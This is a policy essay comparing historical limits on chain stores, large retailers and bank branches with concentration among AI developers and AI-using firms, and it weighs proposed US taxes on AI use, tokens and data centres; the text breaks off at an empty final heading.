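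The repeal also allowed economists to test whether small shops had needed the law. *The Effect of Relaxation of Entry Restrictions for Large-Scale Retailers* (Matsuura and Sugano, 2009) studied areas that had no shop larger than 1,000 square metres in 1997, when the law still applied. It compared each area where one had opened by 2004 with an area that had no new large shop but was similar in population and other ways. Overall, small shops' sales and employment grew at about the same rate in both groups. In provincial areas, small shops did better on several measures where very large stores had opened, perhaps because those stores drew in customers from farther away.

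Matching can account only for differences recorded in the statistics. If companies chose areas that were about to grow, the growth would have helped small shops too and could have hidden the harm from a new rival. Shoppers also travel, so a large shop on a suburban road might take customers from the next area, which the study could have counted as unaffected.

Small shops in Japan did lose market share in these years. Shops smaller than 500 square metres made 64 percent of retail sales in 1997 and 58 percent in 2004. AGU Research, a site run by Aoyama Gakuin University in Tokyo, says the Large Stores Law was a major factor in the sharp decline of local shopping streets since the 1990s. But Matsuura and Sugano found that small shops did no worse where a large one had opened, so much of the decline probably had other causes, such as people moving out of city centres. Hosono (2000), in *An Empirical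 Evaluation of the Large Store Act*, concluded in the year of the repeal that the law had failed to protect small shops in the long run.

Convenience stores, mostly run by national chains or their franchisees, were another reason. They stayed open around the clock and were usually too small for the law to cover. Their market share grew substantially between 1997 and 2004. The law was weakening by then, so it cannot have been the only reason for this growth, but it had never stopped chains from competing through small shops.

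The evidence on workers is less clear. The share of workers in Japanese wholesale and retail trade who were part-time rose from 27 percent in 1997 to 44 percent in 2004. In provincial suburbs where large shops opened, small shops employed more people but paid less in total wages. Matsuura and Sugano think competition may have pushed small shops to replace full-time staff with part-timers, but the same shift was happening across the country.

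### Britain's limits on large stores

In Britain, a planning reform in the 1990s that put up barriers to large stores sped up the decline of independent shops. Sadun (2015), in *Does Planning Regulation Protect Independent Retailers?*, found that the big chains responded by investing in smaller, more central shops, which competed with independents more directly than large stores would have.

Suppose a chain wants to sell £20 million of food a year in a town. One large store on the ring road would take most of its trade from other large stores, since its customers would be families who drive there for a weekly shop. If the council refuses permission, the chain might instead open five small shops on the high street that sell £4 million each. Together they would sell as much food as the large store, but they would compete for people buying a pint of milk on the way home, the customers who were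 keeping the corner shop open.

Like the French study, Sadun relied on differences in local politics, so the result depends on the assumption that politics affected independent shops only through planning decisions. Chains also had other reasons to want small central shops, so the evidence that independents did worse under tighter limits is stronger than the evidence for why. Other research on Britain found that planning limits led to fewer large supermarkets and higher food prices.

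### American limits on store size and chain outlets

Many American towns have capped the floor space of individual shops, mainly to keep out Wal-Mart and other "big-box" stores. Zhou's unpublished 2017 paper, *Does Entry Regulation of Big-box Stores Protect the Retail Sector?*, found 247 places with such a cap by 2012. On a retail trade association's 2004 list, the average cap was about 50,000 square feet, or half the size of a standard Wal-Mart superstore at the time.

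Economists disagree about how these stores affect jobs where no law limits them. Emek Basker found that a new Wal-Mart added about 100 retail jobs in its first year, though the gain later shrank. David Neumark and colleagues found that a new Wal-Mart eliminated about 150. A town that passed a cap to save jobs therefore could not be sure that it would.

Zhou followed towns before and after they passed a cap and compared them with other towns in the same county. The trades that competed with big-box stores ended up with 4 to 6 percent fewer shops and 13 to 17 percent fewer jobs in towns with a cap. The results reversed when the analysis accounted for differences between counties but not between towns. Zhou considers the town-level results sounder because neighbouring towns can have very different zoning rules. But if a cap pushes Wal-Mart into the next town, the study counts the move twice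 and exaggerates the loss. A comparison of chain taxes across a state border could have the same problem.

The same economist co-wrote the best evidence in favour of restrictions, a peer-reviewed study called *Does Restricting the Entry of Formula Businesses Help Mom-and-Pop Stores?* (2021). Kim and Zhou examined rules against "formula businesses", chains whose outlets share a standard name, design or menu. In the towns they studied, the number and proportion of people working in small local businesses rose after the rules passed, mainly because existing small firms shrank less than they otherwise would have. The effect grew over time, and was strong in shops but absent in services.

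All the towns in the sample had an unusual local character. Keeping out chains may help every shop in a town that draws visitors partly because its main street looks different, but the same rule might do nothing for an ordinary suburb. Zhou counted all the jobs in competing retail trades, while Kim and Zhou counted jobs in small local firms. Both results could be right, because a rule could protect 50 jobs at independent shops and keep out a store that would have hired 100 people.

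### North Dakota's pharmacies

North Dakota requires licensed pharmacists to hold a majority of any company that owns a pharmacy, which keeps out most chains, whatever the size of their shops. In *North Dakota State Board of Pharmacy v. Snyder's Drug Stores* (1973), the Supreme Court upheld the rule and overturned its 1928 decision against a similar Pennsylvania law. The rule has had the effect on ownership that its supporters wanted. Shah reports in *Retail Ownership, Wealth Extraction, and Local Economic Development* that independents run about 96 percent of the state's pharmacies, compared with 35 percent nationally.

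It is harder to say whether customers and workers gained. Shah compared areas on either side of the state border and reported that North Dakota's pharmacies employed 3.4 times as many people, paid 22 percent more and charged 2.5 percent less. The paper is unpublished and self-posted, and these numbers are difficult to believe together. They imply that the pharmacies spent about four times as much on wages while charging lower prices. Part of the gap may come from job classification, since a pharmacist in a supermarket across the border may count as a supermarket employee. Insurers also set much of the price of prescriptions, which leaves pharmacies little room to compete on price.

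Shah also calculates that 47 cents of each dollar spent at a local shop stays in the area, compared with 27 cents at a chain. George Schulte's advertisements made a similar claim, that money spent at a home-owned store would "revolve" through the town. Shah's estimate has better support because it comes from official tables of what industries buy from one another. But money that stays in one county does not reach another, so adding it to the rule's benefits overstates the gain for the country as a whole.

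### Bans on branch banking

Limits on bank branches were the closest thing to a severe anti-chain law that lasted for decades. In the early twentieth century nearly every state banned or strictly limited bank branches, and many allowed a bank only one office. Florida's lower house had wanted the same rule for shops. The McFadden Act of 1927 let nationally chartered banks open branches only as far as state law allowed.

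According to Quincy and Xu's *When Capture Fails* (2026), owners of single-office banks supported bans on bank branches because they wanted to avoid competition, and large farmers and small-town merchants did so because they feared that a branch would lend their deposits elsewhere. Rural newspapers attacked absentee owners and Wall Street, much as the campaigners against A&P did. During the 1920s, states with large rural populations also tended to raise the minimum capital for opening a bank. This rule kept out local newcomers as well as distant companies, so in small counties it protected the one or two banks already there.

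The bans helped keep thousands of small banks in business, but they also made those banks fragile. Suppose ten towns each have their own bank, and a bank fails if it loses more than a tenth of its loans. If a bad harvest wipes out a fifth of the loans in one town, that town's bank fails. A single bank with an equal-sized office in each town would lose only 2 percent of its loans and survive.

In the 1930s many small banks failed, and high capital minimums made them expensive to replace. Quincy and Xu found that access to banking fell further and recovered more slowly where these minimums had been high. Rural voters changed their minds as a result. Illinois had to put its banking laws to a referendum, and the county results show that rural voters supported higher barriers to opening a bank in the 1920s but opposed them in the 1930s, especially in counties where banks had failed.

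States then loosened the limits on branches but mostly kept their capital minimums, since those made banks safer. An existing bank could now restore service to a town that could not afford to start a new bank. Household surveys from the mid-1930s suggest that the change led more people to use bank accounts and raised the amounts they held, mainly in rural areas. This evidence comes from a working paper. Because states chose when to loosen their rules, some of the improvement might have come anyway.

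Many limits on bank branches lasted much longer, until states relaxed them and Congress opened the way to nationwide branching in 1994. According to the research Quincy and Xu review, wider branching improved access to financial services and helped local businesses, especially in places with few banks.

Pay in banking fell modestly after deregulation, according to work by Sandra Black and Philip Strahan that Bertrand and Kramarz cite. Protected banks had probably shared some of their extra profit with their staff. The gap between men's and women's pay also narrowed, which suggests that men had received more of that profit.

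### Limits on size and limits on ownership

Rules about who could own a business, or how many outlets it could have, kept large companies out more reliably than rules about the size of a shop. North Dakota's pharmacies and the single-office banks stayed mostly independent, and limits on formula businesses helped small firms in distinctive towns. Chains could not get round these rules by changing the size of their shops, but they could get round size limits by opening more small shops, as they did in Britain. The 1930s taxes instead encouraged chains to run fewer, larger shops, because they charged a fee on each one. Any limit on AI companies that counts only one measure of size would likewise leave them free to grow in other ways.

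France is a partial exception. Its boards limited the size of shops and still seem to have protected small ones, perhaps partly because they judged each application separately and could refuse a chain repeatedly. This power also helped the large stores that had opened before the boards became strict, so the law protected existing firms of every size against new ones.

Most of the harm fell on people who had no say in the decisions. French shoppers paid slightly more for food, but the larger loss was probably the jobs that shops would have created had they been allowed to open. Nobody could identify the people who would have held those jobs. Under the bank laws, rural families had fewer places to save or borrow, and they tolerated this until their own banks failed.

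Workers usually gained less than owners did. The French study found no clear effect on retail pay, partly because many shop workers earned about the minimum wage no matter who employed them. The clearest gains went to bank staff, whose employers had extra profits to share, and to people who already worked for small firms in the towns that kept out formula businesses.

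## How closely does AI-driven concentration resemble the rise of the chains?

Companies that use AI well could grow much as the chains did, but there is little sign so far that they are taking over ordinary industries. AI developers already have far larger shares of their market than any chain had of retailing, yet their prices are falling and cheaper rivals are only months behind. The 1930s record is therefore a better guide to limiting companies that use AI than to limiting developers.

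Writers who compare the chains to modern companies usually choose other retailers. A podcast host at the technology policy think tank ITIF (2021) called A&P the Walmart or the Amazon of its day. Corporate Research Project's *Fighting Chains Stores Past and Present* draws lessons from the 1930s for campaigners against Wal-Mart. Detailed comparisons with AI are hard to find, so any lesson the chains offer for AI has to be inferred from separate records of each.

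### How concentrated are AI developers?

The most detailed figures come from *2026* (2026), a report by Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic. In September 2026, businesses were spending on AI at a rate of $177 billion a year, up from $33 billion twelve months earlier. The leading developers took 69 percent of that money, up from 50 percent. Their share was even larger in the market for direct access to models, which companies buy to use in their own software. Anthropic had 55 percent of that spending, OpenAI 31 percent and Google 9 percent.

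The Herfindahl-Hirschman index, a common measure of concentration, adds up the squares of the sellers' percentage shares, so a market with one seller scores 10,000. Those three shares give about 4,070, up from 2,770 for the same companies a year before. Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, a market above 1,800 is highly concentrated. A&P, the largest chain, made about 2 percent of American retail sales in 1929.

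The leader depends on the measure. Marshall (2026), in *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary*, reported an August survey in which 162 companies named their main platform for AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks.

| Developer | Share of business spending on model access | Share of companies naming it their main agent platform |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 55% | 11% |
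| OpenAI | 31% | 33% |
| Google | 9% | 24% |

The first column weights customers by spending, while the second counts every customer equally, whether it is a bank or a small software firm. The second sample is also small. But three companies had about two-thirds of the market or more on both measures.

Entering frontier AI is much more expensive than starting a grocery chain was in the 1920s, when a grocer could do it by opening a second shop. The cost of the most expensive training run has risen roughly tenfold since GPT-4 in 2023, according to inflation-adjusted estimates in Poleg's *The price of the frontier*. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, reports in *The finances of AI* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026.

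Catching up in AI costs much less than leading. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, of which only about $500 million went to the final training runs of the models it released. Much of the rest paid for experiments, and a rival that learns which ones worked can skip many of them.

This helps explain why open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, stay close behind. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that their lag had averaged four months since January. The gap is wider in some fields, such as cyber skills, where Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at six to seven months. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute estimated four to seven.

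The OECD's 2026 brief *Artificial Intelligence markets* finds that the price of using a language model of a given quality also fell, by nearly 80 percent between January 2024 and April 2026. The number of developers making language models for tasks like reasoning and coding rose from 9 to 47. Eight developers now offer the best performance available at some price, up from two, and a model usually holds that position for only a few months. The saving per task is smaller than this price drop because AI agents use far more tokens, the units of text that a model reads or writes.

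Open models take a much larger share of use than of money. In Menlo's figures, they handled 19 percent of companies' tokens but accounted for 4 percent of the spending. 岳 (2026), in *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍*, a Chinese newspaper's account of the Menlo report, gives average prices of about $0.13 per million tokens for open models and $0.70 for closed ones. A company buying 100 million tokens in those proportions would pay $2.47 for the open models and $56.70 for the closed ones, so open models would make up about 4 percent of the bill. OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026) covers a marketplace that many software developers use to switch between models. Open models handled 78 percent of tokens there in late November, but closed models still took nearly three-quarters of the spending.

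Cheap rivals have not yet taken the leaders' income. Companies will pay five times as much for the strongest model, at least for some work. Spending on open models is also concentrated among a few suppliers. Chinese models receive 89 percent of what American companies spend on open models, and Kimi alone receives 61 percent. Downloads are spread more widely. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) found that developers outside the top 20 had raised their share of downloads from 20 percent to more than half by September 2025.

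There is less competition further up the supply chain. Nvidia had 90 percent of the market for AI chips in 2023, and three companies had 74 percent of the cloud computing market, according to the OECD. The OECD expects the risks to competition to grow, partly because some firms now sell computing power, models and finished services together.

### Are AI-using companies pulling ahead?

Large firms use AI more than small ones, but the smallest are not the furthest behind. *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) charts the Bureau's survey of employers up to early October 2026, averaging six rounds at a time.

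| Employees | Firms that used AI in the past two weeks |
|---|---|
| 250 or more | 40.7% |
| 100 to 249 | 33.5% |
| 50 to 99 | 27.9% |
| 20 to 49 | 23.8% |
| 10 to 19 | 22.1% |
| 5 to 9 | 21.1% |
| 1 to 4 | 23.3% |

Retailers lag behind most trades in using AI. About 14 percent used it in May 2026, compared with 19.8 percent of all firms, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026), which draws on payment records, reports that paid use is growing in businesses of every size but fastest in large and medium ones. Those records miss free tools, which small firms may rely on more.

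These figures count a firm as a user whether it drafts a few emails with AI or runs its call centre on it. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* found that 57 percent of users had put AI into three or fewer parts of the business. *How Organizations Use AI* (2026) found that, among listed American companies, the top 5 percent by revenue were 11.3 percentage points more likely than others in their industry to buy ChatGPT Enterprise, but that larger buyers used it less per employee. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) found deeper use in larger companies. It also found signs that highly valued firms were more likely to adopt AI in the first place, so success may lead to AI use as much as AI use leads to success.

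There is little evidence yet that AI use changes which companies win. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Younger firms used AI more. Nine executives in ten said AI had not affected their firms' productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4 percent over the next three. Even if one company got that whole gain and its rival none, the difference would be about a fifth of the 6 to 7 percent price gap between chain and independent grocers. But the survey came out early in 2026, just as agents began to overtake people as the main users of AI, so the executives may have been judging weaker tools than their firms use now.

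*Will AI Intensify or Weaken Market Competition?* (Firooz, Leduc and Liu, 2026), a draft paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, is the most direct test of whether AI use is linked to concentration. It compares industries where the share of job adverts asking for AI skills grew quickly with industries where it grew slowly. Between 2010 and 2018, a one-standard-deviation faster rise in AI adverts (a typical difference between industries) went with a rise of about 8 percentage points in the leading firm's share of sales. Between 2019 and 2025, the figure was about 0.1 points, which could be chance.

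They explain this by the fixed cost of adopting AI, which large firms can spread over more sales. Suppose AI saves a firm 2 percent of its sales but costs $2 million a year to set up and run. A company selling $300 million saves $6 million and adopts it, while a rival selling $70 million would save only $1.4 million and does not. The large company can then cut its prices and grow. If the cost falls to $1 million, the small rival adopts AI too and wins some customers back. In their model, concentration therefore rises at first and then falls, peaking when about 15 percent of firms use AI. They put current use at 18 percent and predict that concentration will fall.

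That prediction depends on a small margin. Until November 2025 the Census Bureau asked only whether firms used AI in producing goods or services, and by that September no size group had passed about 13 percent. The Bureau then asked about AI in any business function, and the totals jumped. Whether the economy has passed the peak therefore depends partly on which question is used, and the version of the model fitted to the data has only 15.2 percent of firms using AI, almost exactly at the peak. Since 19 October 2026 the Bureau has asked about "Super Intelligence", the name a presidential order now requires for AI, and this may make the results even harder to compare over time. The paper's sales figures also come mainly from listed companies, so they are weak evidence about the smallest competitors.

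The OECD's *Competition in the age of AI* (2026) examines firms that use AI separately from firms that develop it. Firms that adopted older, non-generative AI did not gain significantly more market power, but firms that patented AI raised their markups (prices relative to costs) faster, especially in the technology sector, where AI is the product. This fits the other evidence, which shows market power more clearly among companies that make AI than among those that buy it.

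AI may also make it easier to start a firm. The OECD points to field experiments in which less experienced workers gained most from AI, and reasons that a small team could do work that once needed a large one. This argument is based on costs rather than a count of new firms. In the market for AI tools, new companies lead in some categories and established firms in others. Menlo estimates that new companies have 96 percent of sales in AI coding tools, while established software firms have 91 percent in tools for IT departments and 68 percent in those for personnel departments.

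### Scale and copying

Like the chains, large AI users can repeat a good routine in many places. A bank that works out how to handle insurance claims or loan files with AI can use the same method in all its offices.

Rivals can adopt the same tools faster now than when independent shops were forming voluntary chains. A small firm can rent most of the models that a large bank uses as soon as they go on sale, or run an open model that is a few months older at about a fifth of the price. But it still lacks the bank's private data and the staff to reorganise its work. Voluntary chains had a similar problem with reorganising, because many members insisted on running their shops as before.

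Easier copying makes it more likely that the large users' lead will stop growing without any law. The chains' share fell after 1933 in states that had no chain tax, partly because independents had learned from the chains. If a law limiting AI users passed when the large users' lead was already levelling off, the law could get credit for the change.

Small firms do not control the supply of cheap models the way members of the voluntary chains controlled their own shops. The revised version of *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) points out that developers choose how open to be, and that their choices vary between products and over time. A coalition of model developers and cloud firms argued in July 2026 that open weights strengthen competition and protect customers from lock-in. A firm can keep a model it has downloaded, but it has no say in whether the next version will be open.

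The comparison with chain stores applies poorly to the AI developers themselves. An unemployed worker in 1933 could open a shop in the front room, but entering the market for leading models costs billions, so taxes based on the number of shops in a chain offer few lessons for it. A&P's produce company is a closer precedent. It supplied A&P's competitors, and A&P gave it up in the 1954 settlement. AI developers also supply firms that they compete with. Their own coding agents earn $24 billion of the $34 billion that businesses spend on AI coding tools, while other tools, such as Cursor, run on models bought from the developers.

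One kind of AI concentration can also slow the other. In Jackson and Kanik's (2026) model in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*, a single developer charges more than competing developers would, so other firms adopt AI more slowly and fewer workers lose their old tasks. More competition among developers would speed up the changes that worry workers and small firms. Campaigners in the 1930s did not face this trade-off, because the companies they wanted to weaken were the ones taking their customers.

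### Savings that people can see

A shopper in 1930 could see that the same packet cost less at a chain, but few customers today can tell whether an insurer's use of AI has lowered their premium. Companies that use AI may also be keeping much of the gain from it. Firooz and colleagues found that markups rose more in industries where AI hiring grew faster, both before and after 2019, although this correlation does not show why.

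This changes the politics of a restriction. California's chains defeated a tax on them in 1936 partly by telling shoppers that the tax would fall on shoppers. That argument would be less persuasive against a tax on business software than against one on the chatbots that people use themselves. This also makes the cost of a restriction harder to predict. The Federal Trade Commission's price surveys gave a rough upper limit on what shoppers could lose if a law wiped out the chains' advantage, but nobody has a comparable figure for companies that use AI.

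### Local shops and distant services

A state could tax a chain because its shops had to be where the customers lived. Many companies that use AI, such as hospitals, banks and retailers, also cannot serve a town entirely from elsewhere, so a state could tax them through their premises, staff or local sales.

Developers are much harder to reach with a tax. Wossnig's *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) models a country that buys its AI from abroad, so the developer's profit leaves as a licence fee. Taxes on company profits, robots, computing power or tokens mostly miss that profit. The two that reach it are a tax on sales to local customers and a charge on the fee as it crosses the border. The model assumes that the profit is about an eighth of the country's output, so it is useful for showing where each tax falls, not how much it would raise.

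Michigan or Louisiana is in much the same position towards a developer in California, but a state cannot levy a charge at its border. It could tax a data centre on its land, but a data centre's location is a poor guide to where people use the AI. Even Louisiana's 1934 law, which counted a chain's shops nationwide, taxed only those in the state, and a developer may have no operations of its own there.

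### Speed

Eight years passed between the first chain store tax bill and the Supreme Court's approval of such a tax. Most of the state laws came after that, as the chains' growth was ending. Business spending on AI grew about a hundredfold in the three years to September 2026, and Google's share of spending on model access fell from 21 percent to 9 percent in the last of those years. An AI law that took eight years to settle could easily end up restricting a company that no longer led the market.

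However, spending is a poor guide to how fast AI will change other industries. The chains' share of retail sales roughly quadrupled between 1921 and 1927, and no measure of AI-using firms' market share has yet shown similar growth. AI use today may be closer to the economy store in its first years, when grocers had worked out the method but it had not yet affected most towns.

### Who would campaign

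The people who fought the chains owned businesses and already belonged to trade associations that could write their own bill for Congress. Small firms have less reason to lead a campaign against AI, because many expect to benefit from it. Firooz and colleagues cite a survey in which small businesses saw AI as a way to compete with larger, more rigid companies.

Workers have more to fear, but they are scattered across trades, and many do not expect AI to hurt them. The executives in Yotzov and colleagues' survey predicted that AI would cut jobs at their firms by 0.7 percent over three years, while employees predicted a rise of 0.5 percent. There are also far more workers than there ever were shopkeepers, so they could matter more at elections if they came to expect losses. The 1930s show what organised owners could win, and the retail unions ended up siding with the chains, so the period is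 weak evidence about a movement that employees would lead against their own employers.

The AI companies are behaving differently from the chains too. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has suggested a 3 percent levy on the revenue from AI models. The suggestion carries little risk for him until a legislature proposes a rate, but no chain's president suggested a tax on chains.

### State laws and Washington

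In both cases, states acted before Congress. Four states passed chain taxes in 1927, nine years before the Robinson-Patman Act, and Colorado passed a broad law on AI in decisions such as hiring and lending in 2024, when Congress had passed nothing comparable. But Colorado's law regulates how companies use AI and does not limit how large they may grow, so laws of that kind are not a test of whether a state can slow concentration.

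The federal government's role is almost reversed. In the 1920s and 1930s, Congress mostly deferred to state restrictions, letting state law decide where banks could open branches and whether manufacturers could fix retail prices. With AI, the dispute has been over whether to override the states. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, but that December President Trump signed an order telling the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court. The chains had no such federal help, so they relied on lawsuits and referendums, state by state.

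Voters have also had a less direct say on AI than they had on the chains. In 1936 Californians voted on a chain tax as a separate question, so the result showed what they thought of it. Before the midterm elections of November 2026, Mallory McMorrow, a US Senate candidate in Michigan, included a tax on AI use in a plan to protect workers. A vote for or against a candidate with such a plan shows little about what voters think of the tax, since people choose candidates for many reasons.

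The override dispute affects what researchers can learn as well as who holds power. Economists can still study the chain taxes by comparing neighbouring counties in states that did and did not impose them. If federal law or the courts impose a single rule for AI, researchers will have to compare the United States with other countries, which differ in many more ways than neighbouring counties do.

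## What does the record predict for taxes, price rules and size limits on AI?

The taxes on AI now before Congress would probably raise some money without slowing AI much or reducing concentration among its developers or the companies that use it. Most of the proposed rates are low, and a tax on AI use falls on small companies as well as large ones. Local limits on data centres are the proposals most likely to last, because voters nearly always approve them, but they mainly change where companies build. The 1930s record supports some of these predictions better than others, because the harshest chain taxes never took full effect.

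### The proposals in December 2026

The most detailed bill is the AI Tax and Work Protection Act, which Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced in the House with two colleagues in August. A large developer would pay 2 percent of the market value of the tokens it processes or 3 percent of its revenue from AI, whichever is larger. Both rates would rise if unemployment passed 5 percent, according to Osmonbekov's *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (2026). The money would fund public jobs in fields such as construction and child care, modeled on the New Deal's Works Progress Administration.

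Other proposals tax different things. Leddy's *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals* describes those aimed at data centres, and Thomson Reuters' *Sanders calls for tax on systemically important AI activity payable in equity* gives the terms of the largest proposal overall.

| Who proposed it | What the tax counts | Stated aim |
|---|---|---|
| Greg Casar, House Democrat | Token value (2%) or AI revenue (3%) | Create jobs and slow layoffs |
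| Bernie Sanders, independent senator | Half the shares of companies with over $200 million in AI receipts, once | Give the public a share of AI's wealth |
| Ron Wyden, Senate Democrat | Receipts of data-centre operators | Help workers and communities harmed by AI |
| Andrea Salinas, House Democrat | Data-centre electricity, at 1 cent per kilowatt-hour | Public land, housing and clean-up of waste sites |
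| Gabriel Weinberg, founder of DuckDuckGo | Token charges (10%) | A fund for displaced workers |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | Revenue from model use (3%) | Redistribution |

The investor Mark Cuban has suggested a fixed federal charge per token. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) lists many more options, including fees for data-centre water and a tax on driverless taxis. Interest extends beyond Democrats to Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, who called the push to tax AI companies "not bad", according to CPA Practice Advisor's *Artificial Intelligence Becomes Ripe Target for Taxes*.

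None of these taxes is law. Unpassed bills lapse when this Congress ends in early January, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then control both houses. Their first plans, as described in Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026), cover electricity costs, safety testing and legal liability but not a tax on AI use.

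### The layoff trap

*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) contains the most discussed economic model behind an automation tax. In the model, a company that replaces workers with AI keeps all the wages it saves. The workers then spend less, and other companies bear most of the lost sales. Each company therefore automates more than would be best for all of them together, even if every manager foresees the fall in spending.

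Suppose a task costs $100 when a person does it and $30 when AI does it, a saving of $70. Workers spend half their wages on the industry's products, and those who lose their jobs replace 30 percent of their lost income, so each automated task cuts spending on those products by $35. The cost of fitting AI into each further task rises by $1 for every percent of its tasks a company automates. The company stops automating when the saving, less its own share of the lost sales, no longer covers that cost.

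| Companies in the industry | Lost sales each bears per task it automates | Tasks each automates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $35.00 | 35% |
| 2 | $17.50 | 52.5% |
| 10 | $3.50 | 66.5% |
| Very many | Almost nothing | 70% |

Automating 35 percent of tasks would give the highest combined profits however many companies there are. Only a monopolist chooses that level, because it bears the whole loss itself. A voluntary agreement would not hold, since each company would earn more by breaking it. A tax on profits would not help either, because a company that keeps 80 percent of its profit still earns most by automating the same tasks. A basic income would support the people laid off but barely change the company's calculation.

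In the model, only a tax on each automated task solves the problem. With ten companies, the tax would be $31.50 per task, the part of the $35 loss that falls on the other nine. The tax would be more than the AI itself costs.

The result depends heavily on how much income the laid-off workers recover. If they replaced 90 percent of it, automating each task would remove only $5 of spending. Ten companies would then automate 69.5 percent of tasks, close to the 65 percent that would be best for them, so the trap would hardly matter. The model also counts wages and profits but leaves out what buyers gain from lower prices.

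In Bayraktar's *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (2026), automation lowers total consumption if few households own the profits and workers struggle to retrain. It raises consumption if ownership is broad and productivity gains are larger. A rough test with data puts the United States near the boundary between these two cases. Choi and Connell (2026), in *AI Deceleration (or Acceleration) by Taxation*, conclude that any fixed policy is too fragile while nobody knows whether AI will mostly replace workers or help them. Casar's rising rate partly addresses this problem.

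The layoff model is an argument against size limits like those of the 1930s. If a law divided an industry among more companies, each would bear a smaller share of the sales lost to layoffs, so all of them would automate more. The campaigners against chain stores wanted both many owners and secure jobs, and assumed that the two went together.

### Competition among developers

The best tax also depends on how competitive the supply of AI is. In Jackson and Kanik's model, competing developers earn no extra profit to tax, so the money to compensate workers whom AI replaces has to come from taxing people whose pay AI raises, such as the engineers who build it. If one developer has a monopoly, the government could cap its price or take its whole profit, and then also tax the people whose pay AI raises.

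If a government can tax only part of the monopolist's profit, the profit tax alone cannot cover workers' losses when AI first spreads, because wages fall faster than the profit grows, though it can cover them later. The tax rate on engineers also depends on the government's goal. A government that only wants to keep displaced workers as well off as before AI would raise the tax at first and then lower it, because a growing economy makes the same compensation easier to pay. One that wants them to share equally in the gains would have to keep raising it.

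Today's market has features of both cases, with a few dominant developers and falling prices. Ramzanali notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are not profitable and so pay no federal corporate income tax. A tax on their profits would raise nothing from them yet, which is one reason so many proposals are based on revenue or tokens.

### What a low rate would do

Casar's rates are far below the tax in the layoff model. If the AI for a task costs $30, a 3 percent tax adds 90 cents. In the industry of ten companies, that would cut the share of automated tasks from 66.5 percent to 65.6 percent. Weinberg's 10 percent tax would cut it to 63.5 percent. Casar (2026), in *Tax AI to Create Jobs*, calls slower adoption "a feature as much as a bug", but the tax would slow adoption only a little unless high unemployment raised the rate a lot.

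Even Louisiana's top chain tax fee took about a seventh of the chains' price advantage over independents, while a 3 percent tax on AI would take 90 cents of the $70 saved on each task, or little more than 1 percent. So a 3 percent tax probably would not visibly slow AI where it saves a large part of the cost of a job. This prediction would be wrong if AI use in taxed companies fell well behind that of similar companies abroad.

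The tax would also raise little money for its purpose. Menlo Ventures estimates that businesses pay the leading developers about $122 billion a year, so a 3 percent tax would raise about $3.7 billion. If a public job with health insurance costs $70,000 a year, that would pay for about 52,000 jobs. A rise of one percentage point in unemployment would put about 1.7 million Americans out of work. But spending grew fivefold in a year, and if it did so again, the same 3 percent tax would pay for about 260,000 jobs.

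A tax on AI use would not reduce concentration among the companies that use it, and might increase it slightly. If AI saves 2 percent of sales but costs $2 million a year, only companies with annual sales above $100 million gain from it, and a 3 percent tax on that cost raises the threshold to $103 million. Casar wanted a higher rate for AI that large corporations use, which would reverse the effect, but his bill ties its rates to unemployment instead.

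### A fixed charge on a falling price

*Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) defines a token tax as a percentage added to the bill. On AI use priced at $1, a 10 percent tax is 10 cents. Cuban's fixed charge could also start at 10 cents, but it would not fall with the price. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score was falling about 13-fold a year. At that pace, the same work would cost 7.7 cents a year later, and the 10-cent charge would be 130 percent of the price.

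| Fall in the price of the work | New price | A 10-cent tax as a share of the price |
|---|---|---|
| None | $1.00 | 10% |
| 80 percent (the OECD's estimate for January 2024 to April 2026) | $0.20 | 50% |
| 13-fold (Epoch AI's for one year) | $0.077 | 130% |
| 200-fold (a critic's figure for one year) | $0.005 | 2,000% |

The last figure comes from Dave Friedman's reply to Cuban, which Wossnig summarises. The estimates differ so much partly because they measure different things, but if any of them is right, the tax would soon have a different effect from the one legislators had voted for. The table assumes that the work always takes the same number of tokens. If a newer model needed half as many, the tax on that work would halve too.

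The user in the third row would still be better off, because the full price, with tax, would fall from $1.10 to 17.7 cents. But the work could never cost less than 10 cents, however cheap AI became, so the charge would raise the price of the cheapest uses by the largest percentage. Open-weight models cost companies about 13 cents per million tokens on average, and closed models about 70 cents. A charge of 10 cents per million would add 77 percent to the price of open-weight models and 14 percent to the price of closed ones, which would favour the leading developers over their cheap rivals.

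Inflation made the chain taxes lighter. Michigan's top fee of $250 was 0.42 percent of sales for a shop that sold $59,000 of goods, but only 0.21 percent once prices, and with them the shop's sales, had doubled. Legislators had to raise a chain fee to keep its force. Salinas's electricity tax would probably shrink in the same way, because newer chips do more work with each kilowatt-hour. A token charge would instead grow heavier as prices fell, so legislators would have to keep cutting it to keep it bearable. They would very likely have to revise a fixed charge within a year or two, unless prices stopped falling.

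### Ways round the tax

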